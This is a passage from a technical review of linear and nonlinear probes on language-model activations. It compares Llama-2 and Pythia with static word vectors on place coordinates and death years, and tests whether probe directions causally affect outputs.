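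Neither probe was well tuned. Liétard and colleagues used the same lasso penalty for every representation, which may have put Word2Vec at a disadvantage if its vectors have smaller coordinates. The MLP was trained on only about 2,800 cities, and it was probably more prone to overfitting on activations with 768 or 1,024 coordinates than on word vectors with 300. A study with only one of these probes would have reached a confident conclusion about whether language models know more geography than word vectors, but that conclusion could easily have changed with a different probe.

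Liétard and colleagues concluded that the language models encoded little more geography than Word2Vec. Gurnee and Tegmark object that the largest of these models had only 345 million parameters, about 200 times fewer than Llama-2-70B. They also criticise the earlier work on word vectors for covering only a few hundred well-known cities and finding weak correlations. This criticism is fair to Louwerse and Zwaan but less so to Gupta and colleagues, who used 1,645 cities. Either way, researchers should probe word vectors on the new, larger datasets.

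### Word vectors on the Llama-2 datasets

Barenholtz ran this control for world places and historical figures, using three common sets of static word vectors. The table gives R² on held-out names, averaged over latitude and longitude for places.

| Representation | Places | Year of death | Names covered, places / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 | 85% / 98% |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 | 88% / 97% |
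| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 | 92% / 98% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | all |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.78 | all |

The word vectors' R² is between 54% and 73% of Llama-2-7B's. Word vectors cannot represent a name if none of its words is in their vocabulary, so Barenholtz also compared the models on only the names that GloVe covers. Llama-2-7B's lead over GloVe was 0.41 for latitude, 0.35 for longitude and 0.28 for year of death. These leads were still reliable when Barenholtz resampled whole countries or centuries to account for the similarity of items within them.

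For each of about 16,000 common words, Barenholtz correlated the word's similarity to the place names with the places' coordinates, to see which associations might make location predictable. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and western places to words such as "ucla" and "purdue". The strongest correlations were about 0.45. None of these words specifies a location, but a ridge probe can combine many weak cues. Some of these cues probably depend on the dataset, which leans towards the English-speaking world.

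The signal is also spread across many directions. In GloVe's 300-dimensional vectors, removing the 20 directions that best capture country names lowered R² for latitude by 0.095, compared with 0.032 for similar sets of random words. Removing the directions for words like "north" and "south" lowered it no more than removing those for random words.

### Whole names and equal dimensions

Llama-2-7B's lead could have trivial causes. Its activation at the last token of a name can reflect the whole name, whereas its input embedding for that token reflects only the token itself. The activation also has 4,096 coordinates, compared with 300 for a static vector. Barenholtz tested both explanations with the same ridge procedure.

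| Representation | Latitude / longitude, R² | Year of death, R² |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B, input embedding of the last token | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, average of all input embeddings | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24, 300 principal components | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.76 |

Averaging the input embeddings over the whole name greatly improves predictions of year of death, but brings Llama-2-7B only to about the level of the word vectors. Most of the model's lead over word vectors therefore comes from processing after the input embeddings. Averaging is a crude way to represent a name, though, because if a model splits "Timbuktu" into three pieces, their average is not a vector for the city, while GloVe can have a vector for the whole word. The test also does not rule out that the model recognises the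 name and then retrieves a fixed set of associations.

The number of coordinates explains very little, since Llama-2-7B keeps nearly all of its lead with 300 principal components.

### Vectors for identified entities

An averaged word vector mixes up everything that shares a name, such as Kobe and Kobe Bryant. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, a tool that gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, so that the city and the basketball player are separate. Yamada, Asai and colleagues (2018), in *Wikipedia2Vec*, describe three tasks that train the vectors together:

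- Predict the words near each word in an article.
- Predict the words around a link from the article it leads to.
- Predict which other articles an article is linked with.

The results below cover the 5,984 places and 4,707 people in the test set that have such a vector.

| Representation | Latitude / longitude, R² | Median error (km) | Year of death, R² | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
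| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B's R² on coordinates, and their R² on year of death is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B's. These names are easier than the rest for every representation, so a fair comparison uses Llama-2-7B's scores in this table, not its scores on the full test set.

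Entity vectors and Pythia-2.8B have almost the same R² on coordinates, but the entity vectors' median error is twice as large. This can happen because R² depends on squared errors. Suppose one probe misses the latitude of each of ten cities by 20 degrees, while another misses nine of them by 5 degrees and the tenth by 61. Their total squared errors are 4,000 and 3,946, so R² is nearly the same, but the median errors are 20 and 5 degrees. The probe on Pythia-2.8B evidently places many cities fairly well and a few very badly, while the errors of the probe on entity vectors are more similar in size. Llama-2-7B is better than the entity vectors on both measures, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km.

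### Removing what word vectors predict

Barenholtz also tested how much of the information that the probe reads from the activations is shared with the word vectors. Let S be the table of word vectors and A the table of activations for the same names. Ridge regression finds a matrix B that predicts the activations from the word vectors, which splits A into two parts:

A = SB + (A − SB)

A new probe is then fitted to the second part, the residual. For Llama-2-7B, removing SB removed at most a third of the variance in the activations. However, R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for coordinates, and from 0.78 to about 0.3 for year of death.

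Removing random directions that accounted for the same share of the variance left the scores almost unchanged, so the amount of variance removed cannot explain the drop. Assigning the word vectors to the wrong names before the removal also had almost no effect, so the procedure alone does not damage the activations.

The drop is large, but it follows almost entirely from scores already given. With unlimited data and no penalty, the residual is uncorrelated with the word vectors, so the two explain separate shares of the target's variance:

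R²(S and A together) = R²(S) + R²(residual)

Barenholtz found that adding the word vectors to the activations raised R² by at most 0.01. The left side is therefore almost equal to R²(A), which gives

R²(residual) ≈ R²(A) − R²(S)

The next table compares this prediction, based on the scores of GloVe and Word2Vec, with the measured results.

| Model and target | Predicted R² after removal | Measured R² after removal |
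|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, coordinates | 0.31 to 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Llama-2-7B, year of death | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Pythia-2.8B, coordinates | 0.22 to 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.29 |
| Pythia-2.8B, year of death | 0.20 to 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.25 |

Even if a model's activations contained the exact latitude of every place, removing what GloVe predicts would cut R² from 1 to about 0.53, because GloVe predicts 47% of the variance in latitude. The drop therefore shows that activations and word vectors share information about location, but it is weak evidence about how the model came to hold that information. Barenholtz also notes that the two may overlap only because both identify a place's country or a person's century.

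### World models and word associations

Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding, even for names the probe has not seen, cannot by itself distinguish a model of the world from associations between words. Barenholtz does not argue that language models lack world models.

One objection is that the entity vectors have an unfair advantage. A language model has to infer from the text which Kobe or which Georgia a name refers to, while each entity vector is already assigned to the right entity. Barenholtz accepts this and presents the entity vectors as proof that fixed associations can be enough once the entity is known, not as a like-for-like comparison with a language model.

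The entity vectors also come from Wikipedia, the main source of the places dataset. Yamada and colleagues exclude tables and infoboxes, the summary boxes where articles often list coordinates and dates. But the links between articles contain a lot of geographic information, since an article about a town usually links to its region and to nearby towns. Editors chose these links, so they add information beyond which words occur together. When the vectors were trained without the link task, their correlation with human ratings of how related two entities are fell from 0.71 to 0.61. Yamada and colleagues also provide English vectors trained this way. Probing those would show how much of the R² of 0.79 depends on links.

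The largest language model in the comparison was Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-70B scored higher in Gurnee and Tegmark's tests, and larger models may differ from word vectors in kind as well as in accuracy. However, averaging word vectors ignores word order, so the word-vector scores are a lower bound on how well a probe can do using word associations.

Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether word associations and a map are alternatives. Konkol and colleagues took their results as proof that word vectors capture "nontrivial knowledge about the world", while Barenholtz uses similar results to question whether decoding shows a world model. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, co-occurrence statistics produce map-like geometry, so it is reasonable to say that word vectors contain a coarse map. The control weakens the argument that a good probe score shows the model has gone beyond the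 statistics of its training text, because static vectors summarize those statistics. But if word vectors also contain a map, the control does not show that the language model's map is an illusion.

### What a simple probe cannot rule out

Despite its low capacity, a ridge probe can succeed on static word vectors because they encode location in a form that a weighted sum can read. Louwerse and Zwaan recovered a rough map with only four fitted numbers. Random-label controls don't distinguish language models from word vectors, since probes on both predict real coordinates much better than shuffled ones.

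A difference-of-means probe has the same limitation. Barenholtz applied one to averaged word vectors for the pain sentences of Tagliabue and colleagues. It separated pain from the matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the 25 language models. The gap was clearer on the harder task of separating pain from intense positive experiences. The word vectors did this only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71, while the direction in every language model separated the two.

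A linear probe can also miss some of the information in word vectors, as the MLP results of Liétard and colleagues suggest. Barenholtz's comparison on places and dates therefore does not show whether Llama-2-7B has more information about location than the entity vectors or has similar information in a more linear form. Fitting carefully tuned MLPs to both would help separate these explanations. If the gap nearly closed, the language model's advantage would be mostly the more linear form of its information.

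## Tests of whether a probe reads coordinates or country and century membership

A probe can produce an accurate map from activations that identify only the country each place is in. Word vectors contain much of this country information, because places in one country share a language, institutions and neighbours. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem about their own results, and both they and Barenholtz tested how much of a probe's score depends on information about group membership, such as a place's country.

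### How country membership can produce a map

Suppose a model has three perpendicular directions, one each for France, Egypt and Kenya, and holds nothing else about location. Every French place then has the activation (1, 0, 0), every Egyptian place (0, 1, 0) and every Kenyan place (0, 0, 1). A linear probe can use each country's average latitude as its weight:

predicted latitude = 47 · France + 27.5 · Egypt − 0.5 · Kenya

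| Place | True latitude | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Lille | 51 | 47 |
| Marseille | 43 | 47 |
| Alexandria | 31 | 27.5 |
| Aswan | 24 | 27.5 |
| Lodwar | 3 | −0.5 |
| Mombasa | −4 | −0.5 |

The squared errors add up to 81 and the squared distances from the mean to 2,361, so R² is 0.97. A second set of weights would give longitude, and a plot of the predictions would put all three countries in the right places. But nothing in the activations puts Egypt between France and Kenya. The probe learned that order from the labels, and it could fit the countries' telephone codes (33, 20 and 254) just as easily. A probe for dates can likewise use a direction for each century to fit the dates, even if nothing in the activations puts the centuries in order.

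Leaving a whole country out of the training data can reveal that a probe reads country membership rather than coordinates. If the training data contains only the Egyptian and Kenyan places, ridge regression gives the France direction no weight, because it never varies in that data. The probe then predicts the training mean of 13.5° for Lille and Marseille, which is 33.5 degrees too far south on average. Leaving out Egypt instead gives a prediction of about 23°, only 4 degrees off, because Egypt's latitude is close to the average of the other two countries. A good prediction for a left-out group is therefore weak evidence that the probe reads coordinates when the group is close to the average of the rest.

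### The score of a perfect country or century label

Barenholtz measured how accurate predictions from membership alone can be, using an oracle that receives each place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places. For historical figures, the oracle receives the century of death. The table compares its R² with that of ridge regression on Llama-2-7B. The last row shows the result of replacing each of the probe's predictions with the average prediction for the item's true country or century, which removes all ordering within each country or century.

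| Predictor | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B, averaged by true group | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

A probe that identified only the country could therefore score higher than the one on Llama-2-7B. Averaging the predictions within each country or century raises the scores because those predictions scatter more than they follow the true positions. Llama-2-7B may still store coordinates, since a noisy code for them could also produce an R² of 0.88.

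The perfect score for dates is mostly due to how widely the dates are spread. The years of death in this dataset have a standard deviation of about 450 years, while years spread evenly over one century have a standard deviation of 29. The century alone therefore explains about 1 − 29²/450², or 0.996, of the variance. A century is also just a rounded date, whereas a country is a separate fact from a latitude. Always guessing the middle of the correct century would give a median error of about 25 years. The probe on Llama-2-7B has a median error of 95 years, so it often gets the century wrong.

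### Leaving out countries, centuries and types of entity

Gurnee and Tegmark trained a series of probes, each with one group left out of the training data: a country, a US state, a New York borough, a century of historical figures, a decade of songs, films and books, or a year of headlines. They compared the proximity error on the missing group with the error on that group's test items when the group was included in training. In another series, they left out whole types of entity, such as books or natural landmarks. The table gives their average errors for Llama-2-70B, where random predictions would score 0.5.

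| Dataset | Group in training | Group left out | Type in training | Type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York places | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films, books | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

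Leaving out a country more than doubled the error, while leaving out a century, decade or year hardly changed it. The result for New York boroughs was close to chance. Model size had little effect on the error for a left-out country, which was 0.170 on the 7B model and 0.164 on the 70B model.

When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the left-out countries, the predictions lay in roughly the right direction from the centre of the training data but at the wrong distance. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They also pointed out that the model might instead have a hierarchy of membership features. If it has directions for "Africa" and "Arabic-speaking" as well as for Egypt, a probe can learn weights for the first two from other countries and use them to place Egypt roughly. They conjectured that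 the model has a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a combination of the nearest ones, which would fall between the two explanations.

The tests across entity types instead check whether a model has separate latitude directions for cities and lakes, which a probe could add together. The small increases for places suggest that the directions are largely shared. But a probe would also pass these tests if the model had no coordinates and marked cities and lakes in Egypt with the same "Egypt" direction.

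Songs, films and books had the largest increase, although their rank correlation stayed high when a type was left out. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this to the types being spread differently over time. If films in the dataset were newer than songs on average, a probe trained without films could put them in the right order but date them all too early.

### Leaving out continents and periods

Barenholtz left out much larger groups, one at a time: each of five continents, and each of five periods with about equal numbers of deaths. Each R² for left-out groups is calculated from the combined predictions for all five continents or all five periods.

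| Representation | Latitude / longitude, random split | Latitude / longitude, continent left out | Year of death, random split | Year of death, period left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | −0.52 / −0.89 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 / 0.60 | −0.40 / −0.94 | 0.43 | −0.16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75 / 0.79 | −0.31 / −0.74 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.89 | −0.22 / −0.64 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

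The Wikipedia entity vectors also failed, with −0.03 for latitude, −0.68 for longitude and −0.27 for year of death. Barenholtz concludes that none of these representations generalises well to an unseen continent or period.

Zero is too high a baseline for these scores, however. R² compares a probe with the mean of all the items, but a probe that has never seen a group cannot know a mean that includes it. With five groups of equal size, the mean of the other four is 5/4 as far from the left-out group's mean as the overall mean is. If differences between groups account for a share B of the variance, always guessing the mean of the training data gives

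R² = 1 − [(25/16)B + (1 − B)] = −(9/16)B

Three broad eras account for 80% of the variance in year of death. If the five periods also account for 80%, a probe with no information about the unseen period would score about −0.45. All the representations, including the word vectors, score higher, so each contains some chronological information that carries over to an unseen period.

When people who died between 1600 and 1814 were left out of training, the probe on Llama-2-7B had a median error of 97 years for them. Guessing the mean of the other periods, which is probably near 1350, would be off by about 350 years. For 1386 to 1599, the median error of 108 years means little, because guessing the mean of the other periods, probably close to 1400, would do about as well. The first and last periods lie outside the training range when left out, and their median errors were 509 and 337 years.

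For longitude, by contrast, the probes probably did no better than guessing the training mean. Without the Americas, the training places probably average around 50° to 55° E, while many American places are near 85° W, so that guess would miss by roughly 140 degrees. The median errors for the four representations in the table were between 142 and 153 degrees, with Llama-2-7B the worst.

### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

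Gurnee and Tegmark describe generalisation to left-out groups as "clearly better than random", but the scores for left-out continents look like complete failure. The size of the groups explains part of the difference. If France is left out, the probe is still trained on Belgium, Spain and Switzerland, which share many features with France. If all of Europe is left out, the probe has to predict European coordinates from features learned on other continents.

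The two studies also use different measures. Proximity error compares a prediction with those for all other places, so a probe can do well by getting the region right. Europe contains about 29% of the places in the continent test. If a probe placed every other European place closer to a French town's true location than it placed the town itself, but placed everything else farther away, the town's proximity error would be about 0.29. A probe can therefore average 0.164 without finding the right country. R² uses squared distances in degrees, so predictions in the right direction but at the wrong distance can score very badly.

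R² also has no lower limit, so *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), which probes robot-control models for object positions, reports any value below −1 as −1. Barenholtz pools the left-out groups because a single group has little internal variance, so even a modest shift would give a very low R². Using both measures on both countries and continents would separate the effect of group size from the effect of the measure.

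### Order within countries and centuries

A membership code cannot order places within a country. To test for this, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated what was left. The oracle scores zero on this measure by construction. The probe on Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe.

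These correlations understate how much information the activations contain. As with the word vectors, Barenholtz removed the part of each activation that the item's country or century predicts, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. Removing that part is close to subtracting the group's average activation from each item's activation.

| Model and target | R² before / after removal | Within-group correlation before / after removal |
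|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, latitude | 0.88 / 0.01 | 0.35 / 0.55 |
| Llama-2-7B, longitude | 0.88 / 0.00 | 0.23 / 0.53 |
| Llama-2-7B, year of death | 0.78 / 0.00 | 0.12 / 0.13 |
| Pythia-2.8B, latitude | 0.76 / 0.01 | 0.20 / 0.47 |
| Pythia-2.8B, longitude | 0.79 / 0.00 | 0.12 / 0.49 |
| Pythia-2.8B, year of death | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.09 |

Removing information improves the ordering because one set of weights has to predict differences both between and within countries, and about 96% of the variance in latitude is between countries. The fit therefore favours coordinates that separate countries, even if they add noise within each one.

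In a small invented example that reproduces the pattern, the average latitudes of countries have a variance of 96, and places vary around their country's average with a variance of 4. One entry of the activation vector holds the country's average plus unrelated noise with variance 4. Another holds the place's deviation from that average plus noise with variance 12. The least-squares weights on these entries are 96/(96 + 4) = 0.96 and 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25.

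| | Weight on country coordinate | Weight on deviation coordinate | R² | Within-country correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Country averages removed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

With the full activations, the noise in the first coordinate enters every prediction and makes the order inside each country less clear. After the removal, that coordinate contains only noise, so its weight falls to zero. R² is then tiny because variation within countries is only 4% of the total, and a correlation of 0.5 explains a quarter of that 4%. The same calculation for latitude in Llama-2-7B gives 0.55² × 0.04 = 0.012, close to the measured 0.01. R² can therefore be near zero after the removal even when the order inside countries is fairly clear.

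The ridge penalty may add to the effect by removing some finer detail. To test whether a model orders places within countries, researchers should fit a probe for that purpose rather than rely on a worldwide one.

A correlation of 0.55 rules out a model that stores only the country, but the model could still use a finer membership code, with directions for provinces or states. The test places come mostly from countries in the training data, so a probe could learn a weight for each province. Fitting the within-country probe on some countries and testing it on others would help distinguish such a code from coordinates. Part of the ordering also overlaps with word associations. When Barenholtz removed what word vectors predict beyond country membership, the correlations for Llama-2-7B fell to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same share of variance left them at 0.54 and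 0.52.

The correlation within centuries barely changed after the removal, so it was not low because the probe also had to fit differences between centuries. For these names, a linear probe can read hardly any order within a century. This is not true of all dates, since ridge regression on Llama-2-7B predicts the release years of the songs, films and books with an R² of 0.79, although they were all released within a 70-year period.

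Some newer models also identify countries much more accurately than cities when they answer questions. *GPSBench* (2026) tested how well models link coordinates to places. The models identified the correct country in 59% to 97% of cases, the province or state in 26% to 73%, and the city in 1% to 23%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 96.8% of countries and 23.0% of cities right. Models that store country membership instead of coordinates would produce this pattern, but so would models that store slightly inaccurate coordinates, because a small error changes the nearest city far more often than the country.

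### How each probe family extrapolates

Neither study tested an MLP or kernel probe on left-out countries or periods. The conclusions below about those cases are inferred from the mathematics and from experiments on other data.

The weights of a ridge probe on centred activations can be written as

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

so they are a weighted sum of the training activations. Any direction perpendicular to all of those activations gets no weight, as with France in the three-country example. Along directions that do vary in training, ridge regression extends the same straight line forever. It can therefore predict latitudes beyond the training range, which is right if the model's own coordinate continues in a straight line and wrong if it bends.

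The predictions of an MLP with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) also follow straight lines far from the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove this for very wide networks with one hidden layer and observe it in others, often just outside the training range. They also prove that such a network recovers a linear target if it has enough training data in every direction from the origin. A linear model only needs training data that vary along every dimension. Leaving out a continent could remove some directions from the training data, so an MLP may extrapolate worse than ridge regression even when the language model stores latitude linearly. The MLP's first-layer weights also keep their random starting values in any direction along which the training data never vary, unless a penalty shrinks them. This would add an arbitrary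 error for the held-out continent.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks with high-dimensional inputs often drift towards a constant, rather than extending a slope, as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction that ignores the input, which for squared error is the mean of the training labels. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that both findings hold, but in different settings. Normalisation layers and high-dimensional inputs favour the constant, while a regression network with few inputs and no normalisation keeps its slope. In their example, a ReLU network trained on x² between −3 and 3 follows roughly 6x − 9 beyond x = 3, so it predicts 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. An MLP probe on Llama-2-7B has 4,096 inputs but an unbounded output, so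 it is unclear whether it would drift towards a constant or keep its slope.

Whether a kernel probe can extrapolate to a left-out continent depends on its kernel. Cho, Kim and Hazlett (2024), in *Inference at the data's edge*, explain that kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel returns to the overall mean away from the training data, because a new item's similarity to every training item falls to zero. *Time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes needs priors* (2020) puts the limit of extrapolation at about one length-scale, the distance over which the kernel treats items as similar. If the left-out continent had very different activations, a probe with a Gaussian kernel would therefore predict roughly the training mean, even if the model encoded latitude exactly linearly. A linear kernel gives Bayesian linear regression, which extrapolates as ridge regression does.

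The closest experiment with several probe families is the essay-grading study by Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, in which all five types of probe scored much worse on collections absent from the training data. How a probe fails also depends on the representation. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained probes to read integers between −500 and 500 from embeddings, then tested them from −2,000 to 2,000. The probes were accurate inside the training range with both Word2Vec and BERT. Beyond that range, the predictions from Word2Vec mostly fell as the numbers rose, while those from BERT usually stayed near the highest training value.

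## Interventions that test whether the model uses a probe's direction

A probe can read a fact from a part of the activation that has no effect on the output. Researchers therefore test a probe's direction by changing the activation along it and checking whether the output changes to match. Probes fitted to the same activations can give very different results in this test, and the most accurate probe's direction can have the least effect on the output.

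### How an accurate probe can have no effect

Suppose two coordinates of an activation carry a person's birth year, which has been rescaled to variance 1. The first is the birth year plus noise of variance 1, and later layers use it to write the year. The second is 0.01 times the sum of the birth year and noise of variance 0.25, and later layers ignore it.

| Probe | Weight on the used coordinate | Weight on the ignored coordinate | R² | Change in the used coordinate |
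|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.17 | 66.7 | 0.83 | 0.00006 |
| Ridge, λ/n = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.98 |

The last column shows the effect of replacing the activation's component along the probe's direction with that of someone born two standard deviations later. A complete edit would raise the used coordinate by 2. OLS relies mostly on the trace, which is less noisy for its size, and gives it a huge weight because the signal is so small. The OLS direction therefore points almost entirely along the ignored coordinate. The ridge penalty prevents such a large weight, so ridge regression predicts less accurately, but editing along its direction moves the used coordinate. The trace is a real signal, so OLS would also predict better on new names, and a held-out score would not reveal the problem.

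A probe can also put weight on a coordinate that contains no information about the target. Emneby and colleagues cite a precedent from neuroimaging, where a decoder can rely heavily on a channel with no signal. For example, if one coordinate is the birth year plus noise and another is the same noise, subtracting the second from the first gives the year exactly. But an edit along that direction moves the first coordinate only half as far as it should, and the other half of the change goes to the noise coordinate. A strong penalty helps here too, because it turns the weights towards the covariance direction, which gives the noise coordinate no weight.

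### Swapping birth years between people

Emneby and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B people's names followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit is the decade. They averaged the ten possible digits, weighted by the model's probabilities, to get an expected decade. For example, if the model gives 2 and 4 a probability of 50% each, the expected decade is 3.

For each swap, they took a base person and a source person and changed the activation at the last token of the base person's name:

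new activation = a_base + (v·a_source − v·a_base) v

Here v is the direction under test, scaled to length one. Everything perpendicular to v stays the same. The intervention error is the mean squared difference between the new expected decade and the source person's true decade. The swaps took place at layer 8, where a search over layers had found the largest effect.

They compared OLS and ridge regression with distributed alignment search (DAS), which starts with a random direction, makes swaps along it, and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce the intervention error. DAS is not trained to predict the birth year from the activation.

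| | OLS | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on the fitted names | 0.067 | 0.251 | 0.689 |
| Intervention error | 13.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Variance along the direction | 0.021 | 3.83 | 8.28 |
| Angle to the DAS direction | 84.7° | 26.3° | 0° |

Swapping along the OLS direction gave the same error as not intervening, while swapping along the ridge regression or DAS direction roughly halved it. The DAS direction had the most effect but was the worst predictor, explaining only about 31% of the variance (an error of 0.689 on a target of variance 1).

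OLS spreads its weight over many principal components, so a combination of them might have an effect even if each one alone does not. To check, the researchers ran DAS on only the 100 components with the largest OLS weights, which held 34.8% of the total squared weight. They found no direction that changed the output.

Even the best directions gave only partial control of the output, as Emneby and colleagues acknowledge. If every output moved the same share of the way towards the source's decade, an error of 7.1 would mean they moved only 28% of the way. An edit that made the model give the average decade for everyone would probably also have an error of around 7, because about half of the original error comes from the spread of the source decades. Scoring the same outputs against randomly chosen sources would show how much of the improvement depends on the actual source.

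The agreement between ridge regression and DAS is more convincing. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so the 26.3° angle between these two is very small. The researchers fitted each ridge probe only to predict birth years and used interventions only to choose among about a dozen values of λ, so the choice of λ is unlikely to have created the agreement by chance.

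### A model with known correct answers

The birth-year experiment had fewer than two names per coordinate, so sampling noise could explain why OLS failed. Emneby and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on a small transformer, 64 coordinates wide, for which they could list every input of up to eight symbols.

The transformer's training data came from a three-state hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can work out the probability of each state. These three probabilities, called the belief, are all the observer needs to predict the next symbol as well as possible. The researchers fitted probes to read the belief from the transformer's activations. They then made the smallest change to the activation that shifted the probe's reading to a chosen belief, and compared the transformer's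 output with the exact next-symbol probabilities for that belief.

| | OLS | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.000095 | 0.0040 | 0.0032 |
| Intervention error | 0.214 | 0.00195 | 0.00188 |
| Angle to the DAS plane | 89.8° | 28.9° | 0° |

OLS predicted the belief far better than ridge regression, but its intervention error was about 110 times as large. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight. Variation that small may be little more than rounding error. More data would not have helped, because the dataset already contained every sequence.

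### The best λ for prediction and for intervention

In the hidden-Markov experiment, the ridge probe that worked best for interventions had a prediction error of 0.0049 on held-out sequences, compared with 0.00043 for OLS. Choosing λ by cross-validation would therefore have favoured a much weaker penalty, and possibly a probe whose interventions had no effect.

The answer for Llama-2-7B is less certain. Emneby and colleagues tested many values of λ, but they report held-out errors only for λ = 0 and λ = 10,000, and the stronger penalty predicted better. The ridge probe's errors on training and held-out names were almost equal, which suggests that the best λ for prediction is above 0 but somewhat below 10,000.

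Too large a penalty also weakened the interventions. On Llama-2-7B, as λ grew, the ridge direction turned towards the DAS direction and then away. Sampling noise in the highest-variance directions could explain this. The largest principal component has a standard deviation of 160, so its chance covariance with birth year across 8,000 names is typically about 160/√8,000, or 1.8. A useful direction with variance 10 and a correlation of 0.5 with birth year has a covariance of 1.6. At λ = 10,000, the useful direction's weight is about 2,000 times larger than the principal component's, but with an extremely large λ the two get similar weights, and a swap mostly transfers unrelated variation.

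Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the λ with the lowest intervention error. Measuring this error requires knowing the correct output after each edit, which is easy to define for decades but harder for a city's latitude. Their proof shows why OLS tends to fail, but they warn that it doesn't show that ridge regression will find the direction a model uses.

### Why the molecule study chose OLS

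*Molecules Meet Language* takes the opposite position: it uses OLS for steering and treats ridge regression as a tool for prediction. Its model compresses a molecule, written as text, into 256 numbers and rebuilds the molecule from them. The researchers moved those numbers along a probe's direction, decoded the result, and measured the new molecule's properties. Starting from 50 molecules, moves along OLS directions steadily changed six properties, including fat solubility, polar surface area and the number of heavy atoms.

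They avoid ridge regression because the penalty may shrink or rotate the weight vector relative to the OLS solution. Shrinking makes no difference, since they rescale every direction to length one before using it. Rotation matters, but it is a drawback only if the OLS direction is better. In the experiments by Emneby and colleagues, rotation made the probe's direction effective. The molecule study never steered with a ridge direction, so it offers no evidence about which direction is better.

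| | Birth years | Molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Examples used for fitting | 8,000 | 635,522 |
| Coordinates | 4,096 | 256 |
| Examples per coordinate | 2 | 2,483 |
| Directions tested by intervention | OLS, ridge, DAS | OLS |

With nearly 2,500 molecules per coordinate, OLS has little noise to amplify. When the researchers refitted the probes on resampled data, the directions hardly changed. A modest penalty would probably have given almost the same directions.

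In the study, the average R² was 0.707 with OLS and 0.741 with ridge regression. But with 256 weights and 635,522 examples, overfitting should increase OLS's unexplained variance by only about 0.04%, and a ridge penalty cannot improve R² by more than overfitting lowers it. Some other difference between the two fits, such as the data or the preprocessing, probably produced most of the gain.

The two studies therefore conflict much more in their advice than in their evidence. Both also indicate that a probe can predict a property well without giving a reliable direction for steering. In two simpler versions of the molecule model, probes predicted several properties fairly well, but their directions were unreliable for steering. In one version, moving along a direction often left the molecules unchanged for long stretches and then altered them abruptly. In the other, the molecules changed more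 readily, but some properties levelled off or reversed as the steering got stronger. The hidden-Markov result shows that OLS can fail even without sampling noise, so a large dataset does not guarantee a useful direction. Steering the molecules along both OLS and ridge directions would test the disagreement directly.

### Edits along PLS directions

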